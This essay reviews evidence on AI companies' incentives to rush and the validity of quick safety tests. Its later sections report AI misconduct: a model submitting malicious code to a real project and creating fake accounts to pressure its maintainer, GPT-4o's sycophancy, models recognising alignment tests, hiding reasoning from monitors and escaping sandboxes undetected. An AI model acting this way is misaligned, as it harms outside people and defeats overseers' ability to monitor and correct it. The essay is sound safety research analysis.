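Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives. Eighty percent said that if their company were about to miss an earnings target, they would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance. Fifty-five percent said they would delay a new project, even if that slightly reduced the company's value. Seventy-eight percent would give up some value to keep earnings smooth, though most would give up only a little. The answers were not checked against what the executives later did, but they are easier to believe because they are unflattering.

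In *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2015) matched listed American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industry, assuming that a private company's few owners press it less for quick results. The listed companies invested substantially less and reacted less when their investment opportunities improved. The gap was widest in industries where share prices respond most to earnings news, because managers there who worry about the share price have the most to lose by investing.

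Feldman, Kawano and colleagues (2021), in *Investment Differences Between Public and Private Firms*, used corporate tax returns and found the opposite. Listed companies invested more than comparable private ones, particularly in research, and shifted their investment towards research after listing. Asker and colleagues had measured spending on fixed assets such as buildings and equipment. Safety work is more like research than like investment in fixed assets, so the tax study is probably the better guide to how much of it a listed company will fund. Neither study shows which research projects a company picks.

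In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, Bernstein (2015) compared companies that completed a share offering with companies that filed for one and withdrew. He didn't simply compare companies before and after listing because they tend to list just after a success. Companies are more likely to withdraw if the Nasdaq index falls in the two months after they file, and the index has little to do with the quality of any one company's research. Going public didn't change the number of patents, but it cut the quality of the company's own inventions by about 40 percent, measured by how often later patents cited them. Many of the best inventors left, and those who stayed did less influential work. The decline was smaller where the chief executive also chaired the board and was therefore harder to dismiss. Impatient shareholders are only one possible cause, since sudden wealth might also explain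 why inventors leave.

Kaplan (2018), in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?*, thinks the worry about short-termism is mostly mistaken. If critics had been right about American companies over the decades they have made this complaint, the missed investment should have reduced profits by now, yet profits were close to record levels. Private-equity funds should also have earned very high returns by buying neglected companies and investing patiently, but their returns don't suggest that they did. This is a strong argument against the view that companies are damaging themselves. It is weaker when the damage falls on other people, whose losses may never show up in the profits Kaplan examined.

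*The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (Terry, 2023) finds that companies that only just met analysts' profit forecasts had lower growth in research spending, which suggests that managers held back research to meet the forecasts. In a model fitted to the data, pressure to hit profit targets raises a company's value by about 1 percent because it restrains wasteful managers, but lowers social welfare by about 1 percent because the lost research would have benefited others.

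### What venture investors want to know early

Most AI companies have been privately held for most of their lives, and many grew on venture capital. In *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation*, Lerner and Nanda (2020) explain why venture capital funds back a narrow range of technologies, notably software. A fund usually has about ten years to return its investors' money. It also invests in stages and drops companies that look unpromising, so it prefers projects that show early whether they will succeed.

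Suppose a project costs $10 million and has a one in ten chance of being worth $60 million. If the investor can't tell whether it will succeed until all the money is spent, the average loss is $4 million. If the first $1 million is enough to find out, the investor spends the other $9 million only one time in ten. The average cost falls to $1.9 million, and the average profit is $4.1 million. The project may take equally long in both cases.

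This calculation does not depend on impatience, and a public funder would do it the same way. Preferring early information therefore doesn't distort decisions in itself, but it can when that information is about sales. A fund can learn within months whether customers like a chatbot, then pay for the next stage without ever finding out how the chatbot affects people over five years.

### Anthropic's shareholders and founders

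Anthropic's investors have behaved as if they are willing to wait for a return. In 2025 the company had revenue of $4.6 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion, up from $2.98 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses*). In November 2026, Anthropic (2026) offered 980 million shares to the public at $83 each. The price was above the expected range of $70 to $78 and valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). The shares then opened 34 percent higher (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*).

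Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. At that rate, the offer price was about 22 times annual revenue. The finance professor Aswath Damodaran reached a similar valuation, $1.475 trillion, using assumptions about revenue in 2036 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs*, 2026). A price that high makes sense only if Anthropic earns large profits many years from now.

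Shareholders also have limited power to hurry the company. Anthropic is a *public benefit corporation*, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The seven founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, generally elects and removes a majority of the board.

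That majority is less secure than it sounds. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) explains that the trust chooses three of the seven directors outright, and shareholders, with the founders in the majority, choose another three. The trust helps nominate the seventh, but needs the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trust cannot decide everyday matters, and that trustees who disagreed with the directors would have to go to the trouble of removing them.

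In Bernstein's data, innovation suffered less after listing where the chief executive was hard to dismiss, so the founders' control may protect slow research at Anthropic. But it protects whatever the founders want, and they also need money to run the company. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at $750 billion. Some contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, while customers can cut their use fairly quickly. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed, by Mowshowitz's count, and the share sale raised roughly $79 billion more before fees. The two sums cover a little over a quarter of the commitments. The rest has to come from future sales or investors, so even patient founders can't let revenue fall for long.

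Anthropic acknowledges to investors that commercial goals and competitive pressure enter into its safety decisions, EconoTimes reports. It also warns that its models may improve faster than its ability to "develop, validate, and implement" safety measures (quoted by Mills). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company further warns it may get worse at measuring whether its models behave as intended, because the models are getting better at hiding their aims. Such warnings are weak evidence of what managers expect, because lawyers write them to protect the company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, however, thinks the S-1 as a whole plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

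### OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence

On paper, OpenAI's rules give shareholders even less say over safety. In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation kept about 26 percent of the shares and the right to appoint and dismiss the company's directors. Under an agreement with Delaware's attorney general, directors deciding safety and security questions must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. A committee of the foundation's board can stop a release.

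Anthropic's directors have to weigh safety against profit, while OpenAI's are supposed to ignore profit when safety is at stake. However, after OpenAI's reorganisation, almost the same people sat on the boards of its foundation and its company. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether a director who approved a release had ignored profit, since nearly every release can be defended as serving the mission.

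Safe Superintelligence went further and offered no products. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They announced that their business model would keep safety and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". By April 2025 investors had valued the company at $32 billion, although it still had nothing on sale. Some investors will evidently fund AI research for years without asking for revenue.

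In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said the company might release something earlier than planned, if progress took longer than expected or because people benefit from seeing powerful AI at work. The second reason isn't financial. Some evidence about safety comes only from use, so a company that releases nothing avoids some commercial pressure but gives up that evidence.

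### Days or months of testing

Release schedules show a company's horizon more directly than its legal structure does. OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. For GPT-4o, released in May 2024, staff said they had to fit the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week (Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski, 2024, *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe*). OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams.

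*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Criddle, 2025) reported that some testers had only days with o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. METR, which tests models independently, also described its time with o3 as relatively short. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient.

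That reply is partly right. A team with more computers and better software can run in a week tests that used to take months, and still catch common failures just as well. But an automated test only covers dangers that somebody has already thought of, and the GPT-4 tester's account suggests that people need time to think of new ones. These reports support the view that testing time shrank between 2023 and 2025, but they come from a few insiders at one company, and nobody has published a consistent record of testing times across the industry. They are also a poor guide to late 2026, when OpenAI was warning that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

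### Why patient companies might still rush

A company may hurry because a rival is close behind, even if its owners are willing to wait. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies competing to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Each company splits limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of being first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. When more companies divide the same total resources, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and at greater risk. Beyond a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good.

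A simplified example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose AGI has a one in five chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every company 600, whoever builds it. Otherwise it earns its builder 100 and the others nothing. Building it is worth −40 on average (80 minus 120), so a company with no rivals would not build it. But if a rival will build it anyway, staying out is worth −120. Two equally matched companies therefore both race, and each can expect −80 (40 minus 120).

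Suppose each company could run a slow safety study that would halve the risk from its own system. If only one company runs the study, that company's chance of being first drops from one half to one quarter.

| Average result for a company | Rival skips the study | Rival runs the study |
|---|---|---|
| Company skips the study | −80 | −45 |
| Company runs the study | −82.5 | −15 |

The company does slightly better by skipping the study if its rival skips it, and much better by running the study if its rival runs it. Both can get stuck skipping it, at −80, even though neither discounts the future. If one company could commit to running the study, its rival would run it too, because the rival would then get −15 instead of −45. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find something similar in the full model. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over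 safety*, a company that convincingly commits to a slower and safer approach should lead its competitors to slow down, which can leave all of them better off.

Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few companies, it can also make AGI safer, because they have room to spend on both speed and safety, but past a critical number of companies it makes AGI more dangerous. The effect of adding competitors depends on the model's assumptions. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who push an unsafe activity towards an unknown threshold that threatens them all, and who can't invest in safety separately. There, the danger appears as soon as there are two competitors, and further ones make everyone less reckless. So theory gives good reason to think that rivalry is dangerous, but less reason to think that four companies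 are worse than three.

Both models represent danger as a single quantity, so neither implies that companies will prefer quick safety tests to slow ones. To predict that preference, we have to add that a safety project's main drawback in a close race is the delay it causes, and that waiting for a project that won't produce results for a year causes a long delay. A company can avoid the delay by releasing the model while the study runs, as it usually can with research on users.

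The companies' policies fit the race model. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a public exchange in which Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, listed company decisions that seemed to put speed first. One was the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its rules for handling dangerous models. This version dropped earlier commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary flexibility and argued that a company has far more influence on industry standards when it is at the front. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework similarly allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without similar safeguards.

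### Requests to slow down

In 2026, leaders of AI companies asked for rules that would bind everyone, as might be expected if the companies rush because of one another. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk.

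*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law for the leading AI companies. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the share filing, Anthropic will accept the evaluators even if other companies do not, but wants the other steps to apply across the industry.

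David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the large companies want rules that suit themselves. Bueno de Mesquita's explanation is less hostile but also relies on self-interest. He told the University of Chicago that companies may support common rules because the rules would ease the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. Both readings explain why a company might ask for a slowdown while continuing to release models. Nolan points out that Anthropic released a more powerful version of its Opus model in September while it was lobbying for a slower pace. The requests are fair evidence that leaders feel hurried, but they show little about how long those leaders would wait without that pressure.

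### Patience about profit and patience about evidence

Investors can wait ten years for a profit because they get news of the company's progress in the meantime. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, but Mowshowitz still called the growth weak and linked it to a period when the company's models compared less well with rivals'. Shareholders who accept billions in losses may be much less patient about a late model. This fits Aghion and Stein's idea that the stock market can reward growth instead of profit margins. Slow safety work produces no comparable quarterly figures to keep investors patient.

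AI companies do give up revenue for safety. Mowshowitz relates that Amodei, replying to Calvin, listed costly steps Anthropic had taken, including delaying its Mythos model and blocking a wide range of biological questions. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. A company that cared only about the next quarter would find it hard to hold such models back.

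But the companies already had evidence of danger in these cases. Amodei says the biological safeguards followed worrying results in trials, and the unreleased models had been hard to control in internal tests. A company needs a different kind of patience to hold back a model that has passed its tests, on the grounds that some harms take longer to appear. OpenAI showed some of this patience in 2019, when it released GPT-2, an early text generator, in four steps over nine months to watch for misuse before each larger version. GPT-2 was a research model, though, with no paying customers waiting for it.

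Even the 90-day waiting period in Amodei's proposal is short compared with the time some studies take. It would be long enough for a four-week trial like those of Fang and colleagues or Kirk and colleagues, but it would end a month before the second of the four surveys in Folk and Dunn's year-long study of loneliness.

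## Do quick AI safety tests predict the outcomes that matter?

A company with a few weeks before a release can use only the safety tests that fit into that time. Validating these tests as surrogates for real-world harm would require evidence that models with better scores before release go on to cause less harm. Very few studies compare test results from before a release with what happened afterwards. Most research on AI safety tests examines whether they give consistent results or resemble real use.

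### The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. Researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as a model exploiting quirks in the people who judge its answers instead of giving better answers.

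OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the problem worse.

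Before the launch, OpenAI ran the new version on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and habits with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, and none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

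The only warning came from staff who talk with each new model. Some thought this one's behaviour felt slightly off, although they were more worried about tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI went with the numbers over their impressions. Two days after the rollout finished, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version the next day.

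The A/B test was a poor check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. Training had pushed the model towards answers that users rate highly, and the test then found that users liked its answers. That result was likely whether or not the answers were good for users. Likewise, all the heart patients in CAST had shown the desired change in their heartbeats before the main trial began.

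But the staff's conversations with the model were also a quick test, and the staff were right to warn about what they found. OpenAI mistakenly trusted the quick results it could count over the ones it couldn't, which is close to the bias that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe. Sycophancy was also quickly verifiable, since a team could have tested for it in a day if somebody had written the test. It would take far longer to learn whether months of milder flattery harm people, and neither of OpenAI's accounts includes any measurement of harm.

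OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. It later added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to block launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests look good, and to rely on testers' judgement if necessary. It planned to let volunteers try some models early.

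Long-term satisfaction is a better surrogate than a thumbs-up, but still a surrogate, since people can be satisfied for years with something that is bad for them. The case is good evidence that quick measurements can mislead a company. We can infer little from it about why OpenAI relied on them, because OpenAI doesn't mention investors, rivals or a deadline in its accounts of it.

### What safety benchmarks measure

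A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Ren and colleagues' *Safetywashing* (2024) examined how scores on safety benchmarks relate to general abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, across dozens of models. If models with greater general ability consistently score higher on a safety benchmark, the correlation is close to 1 and the benchmark adds little to what their developers already knew. Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated highly with both general ability and the amount of computing power used in training. A company could therefore present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to.

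A safety benchmark can correlate highly with general ability and still measure real safety. A model that knows more medicine will probably give fewer dangerous answers about drug doses, which makes its users safer. But that kind of safety tends to improve as models grow, with or without a safety team, so a company that judges its safety research by such a benchmark may reward work that made no difference. Ren and colleagues compared safety scores with ability and computing power rather than with harm, so their results don't show whether any of the benchmarks predict harm.

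More recent work has found that the scores themselves are unstable. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports tests of six leading models on four benchmarks, covering social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy. The researchers published their main plan in advance. Measured safety shifted by about 5 to 20 percentage points when they presented the same items as multiple-choice questions instead of open ones. A shift of that size could reverse the order of two models that score 85 and 80 percent, unless it moves both scores equally. The researchers added the sycophancy test late because they discovered that the items they had first chosen did not test a safety property.

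They also estimated the *reliability* of a single safety score that combines all four benchmarks. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between models, from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). The data were compatible with any value from 0 to 0.879, and the researchers advise against basing release decisions on such a score. Low reliability also limits prediction, because in standard test theory a score's correlation with any later outcome can't exceed the square root of its reliability. A reliability of 0.25, for example, limits the correlation to at most 0.5.

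Companies usually run these benchmarks on the model alone, although people use it inside a product with web search and other tools. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that access to search changes a model's output in ways that accuracy scores miss. It argues that no regulator would accept a product safety test run once, in one setting, and reported as a single pass rate. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) similarly questions refusal rates, which may reveal little about long conversations, tool use or people who rely too much on a model.

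These are reasons to expect quick tests to predict outcomes poorly, but they don't measure how well the tests predict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes closer to a measurement, with an example of error-prone models that scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones.

### Tests that models recognise

Unlike a tumour being measured by a doctor, a language model may notice that it is being tested and behave accordingly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the technical paper on OpenAI's replay method, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how easy tests are to recognise. They showed records of work by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to separate copies of the model and asked whether each record came from a test or from real use. The copies labelled between 98.9 and 100 percent of the records in each group of ordinary tests as tests, compared with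 5.4 percent of real conversations. Many of the tests were recognisable from exam-style questions and other obvious features.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted. Williams and colleagues therefore also searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspected a test of *alignment*, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend. Such signs appeared in 27 percent of runs in tests for scheming (secretly working against the developers) and 1.2 percent of runs in tests for cheating on tasks, compared with 0.018 percent in real use. The problem is therefore worst in tests for deliberate misbehaviour, where a model that hides its behaviour would do the most damage.

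Replaying real conversations can make tests harder to recognise, which fixes part of the problem. When OpenAI did this, the model labelled 5.1 percent of the replays as tests, almost the same rate as for real use. But replays mostly contain ordinary requests. To find out how a model behaves in a rare and dangerous situation, testers usually have to invent one, and invented situations are easier to recognise as tests.

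A model that suspects its character is being tested may behave better than it would in use, while one that believes its surroundings are simulated and nobody can be hurt may behave worse. Testers need to know which belief the model holds to tell which way a result is biased, and they learn about these beliefs mainly from what the model writes.

### Saying that an attack is harmful, and attacking

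A quick way to test a model's judgement is to ask it a question. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has compared such answers with a model's actual conduct in an incident that began by accident. In July 2026 it gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had allowed internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026)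 concludes that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode without internet access. They restarted the model just before it submitted the code, giving it a summary of what it had done so far. They edited the summary to include up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue, and separately asked it about the situation.

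After about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. With all 16 statements, it still kept attacking in each of 25 runs. Even when the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. In a wider comparison, six of the seven models often attacked under conditions where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between what models said and what they did depended on the wording of the question. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, all Anthropic models.

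Nearly all the models answered the question about harm correctly once the summary contained enough statements, but their conduct differed widely. A customer or regulator who relied on that question could not have told the more dangerous models from the safer ones. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) makes the broader case against using questionnaires to assess the safety of AI agents.

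Järviniemi and colleagues tested how common such attacks are by running eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, several times each. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and which reasons its output included when it didn't.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave for not going ahead |
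|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

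The two zeros offer only limited reassurance. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack seemed impractical, so it might attack where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly gave better reasons, but it belongs to a group of newer Anthropic models that often suspected their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of runs. The fall from 60 percent to zero could reflect better training, better recognition of tests or both, and the researchers can't tell which. Anthropic and the institute disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

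GPT-6 Astra's result has the opposite weakness. In 89 percent of runs, its reasoning described the results it received as fabricated, so the 32 percent figure may exaggerate what it would do to real people. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend counting bad behaviour as evidence when a model believes it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 had also described a real maintainer as fake.

All these tests involved hacking exercises with safeguards off, so the percentages don't show how often the models misbehave in ordinary use. The tests do show that asking a model about right and wrong is a poor substitute for watching it work on a difficult task.

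### Written reasoning as a safety signal

Much of this evidence comes from the reasoning that models write out before they act. Testers read it to find out why a model did something, and companies use other AI models to monitor it for signs of trouble. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. In the technical report on the same work, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

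One of these properties is that models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), gives the institute's figures. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning cannot check the work the model does without writing it down.

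Newer models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures on how often models leave content out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

Monitors that see only a model's actions are not a full replacement. In a test where researchers told models to break out of a weakly protected simulated environment, 45 percent of the attempts by Mythos 5.2, a later version of Mythos 5, succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of its runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of them overall. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps, and 凤凰网 reports that the institute still considers monitoring useful.

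A model's reasoning can also mislead when it is complete and easy to read. In the Mythos 5 replays, the model often justified its attacks by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. It based this claim on things that are just as common among real programmers, such as using an AI coding assistant. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed a similar incident, because the model's false reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

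A surrogate that worked for one generation of models can therefore fail for the next. If a study of 2024 models had found that those with harmless-looking written reasoning also behaved harmlessly, the result might not hold for a model that does more of its reasoning without writing it down. Losing access to the reasoning may matter less for ordinary chat. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the program that graded answers for misaligned behaviour, the average error of their forecasts rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

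### Forecasts checked against real use

The study by Williams and colleagues comes closest to a validation study in this field because it compares forecasts made before a release with rates of misbehaviour afterwards. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour and three releases, the forecasts and the observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

That figure slightly overstates how well the method predicts. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so even a crude forecast will get the broad pattern right. For GPT-5.4, the researchers compared their method with the simplest possible forecast, that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as in the previous model. Replaying conversations did better for only 11 of the 20 kinds, and the statistical test they had specified in advance showed no overall advantage. Replaying did better for 8 of the 11 kinds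 whose true rate had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

They also checked a test that OpenAI uses in launch decisions, which consists of prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The true rate had changed substantially in 13 comparisons. The difficult prompts correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 7 of them, and replaying conversations did so in 12. Tossing a coin would get at least 7 of the 13 right half the time. Thirteen comparisons is a small sample, and the prompts are meant to stress a model rather than forecast its behaviour. But a better score on them gave a company little reason to expect better behaviour in use.

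The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. They traced most of their large errors to technical differences between the replay system and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

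Quick tests have also found faults in time to act on them. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI tested it on replayed coding work by its own staff and found it more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. A later analysis showed that replaying conversations would also have exposed calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before that model's release. Such tests can be useful without predicting rates of harm, because a serious fault is worth repairing however common it is. It is harder to know how reassured to be when a test finds nothing.

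Outsiders can get some of the benefit by using public data. When Williams and colleagues replaced OpenAI's private records with a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but they could still predict which of two models would behave better about 64 percent of the time.

The study links a model's behaviour before release to its behaviour after release, but it did not test whether that behaviour harms anyone. It measured later behaviour by how often an automatic grader flagged the model's answers in real conversations. The same grader had scored the replays. If it failed to detect a subtle kind of flattery, it would do so both times, and the forecast would still look accurate.

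### What a validation study would need

To find out whether a sycophancy score predicts harm to users, researchers would have to fix the test in advance and apply it the same way to many models. They would also need a later outcome that doesn't come from the same grader, such as users' loneliness or dependence after six months, measured by people who don't know the scores. They could then calculate how strongly the scores correlate with that outcome.

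Comparing one chatbot's users with another's would mislead, because different people choose different products. A company could avoid this problem with an A/B test that randomly assigns users to the old and new versions. It could keep each group on its version for six months instead of a few days, then survey both. As with medical trials, each release would then provide one point on a graph, with the change in the sycophancy score on one axis and the change in users' loneliness on the other.

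The graph would need many points. If ten releases showed a correlation of 0.6, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.89, so the test could be useless or excellent. With 50 releases, the interval would run from 0.39 to 0.75. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year in ChatGPT. At that pace, one company would take ten years to reach 50 releases, while five companies that pooled their results would take two years, plus the time needed to observe the last outcomes.

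Companies also release only the models that do well enough on their tests. The study would therefore contain few models with bad scores, and the correlation would probably understate how well the test predicts outcomes. Small trials with volunteers could include models with worse scores, but only if the likely harms were mild enough to risk. Companies also withdraw or repair models that cause trouble, as OpenAI did within days in the GPT-4o case, so the worst versions would never reach the six-month survey.

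Even a model that stays on sale may change. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next, possibly because OpenAI was adjusting the model's instructions. Researchers would therefore need a record of which version each person used and when.

Each kind of harm would need its own study, since a test that predicts dependence on a chatbot may not help predict whether criminals will misuse it. Catastrophes should always be too rare for researchers to correlate them with test scores. The closest substitutes are less serious events of the same kind, such as foiled attacks. Researchers could check whether test scores predict those, but they would have to assume that the same link holds for catastrophes.

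Finally, the researchers should fit the line without the newest models, then check how well it predicts the outcomes for those models. A company deciding on a release needs to know whether the test works for a model that did not exist when the study began.

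## What safety work do AI companies do, and what do they leave undone?

One gap in AI safety research is long studies of users that could validate a quick test. Two groups of researchers looked for other gaps by counting what the companies publish. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) reviewed papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80 papers on building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or to help people do large-scale harm, and put each in the category that fitted it best.

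| Research area | What the researchers try to do | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, even where people struggle to judge | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | Keep models from failing on unusual inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | Test models for dangerous abilities | 9 | 11% |
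| Power-seeking tendencies | Find out whether models seek power, and prevent it | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | Get models to report their beliefs accurately | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Build systems that are safe from the start, for example with formal proofs | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | Remove a model's ability to do certain dangerous tasks | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Give a model a flaw on purpose, such as deceptiveness, in order to study it | 1 | 1% |
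| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from AI systems interacting with each other | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the damage from a model that may be working against its developer | 0 | 0% |

Companies don't publish everything, so Delaney and colleagues also considered three incentives for companies to do each kind of research. A reputation for safety attracts staff and customers. Some research helps a company comply with regulation, such as rules that would require it to explain an AI system's decisions. Other research makes the product more useful. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots better at answering people's questions, which helps to explain why it tops the table.

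The analysis excludes the values of founders and staff. All three companies were founded partly to reduce large-scale risks from AI, but it is unclear how that motive affects which research areas they choose, and it may weaken as more money is at stake.

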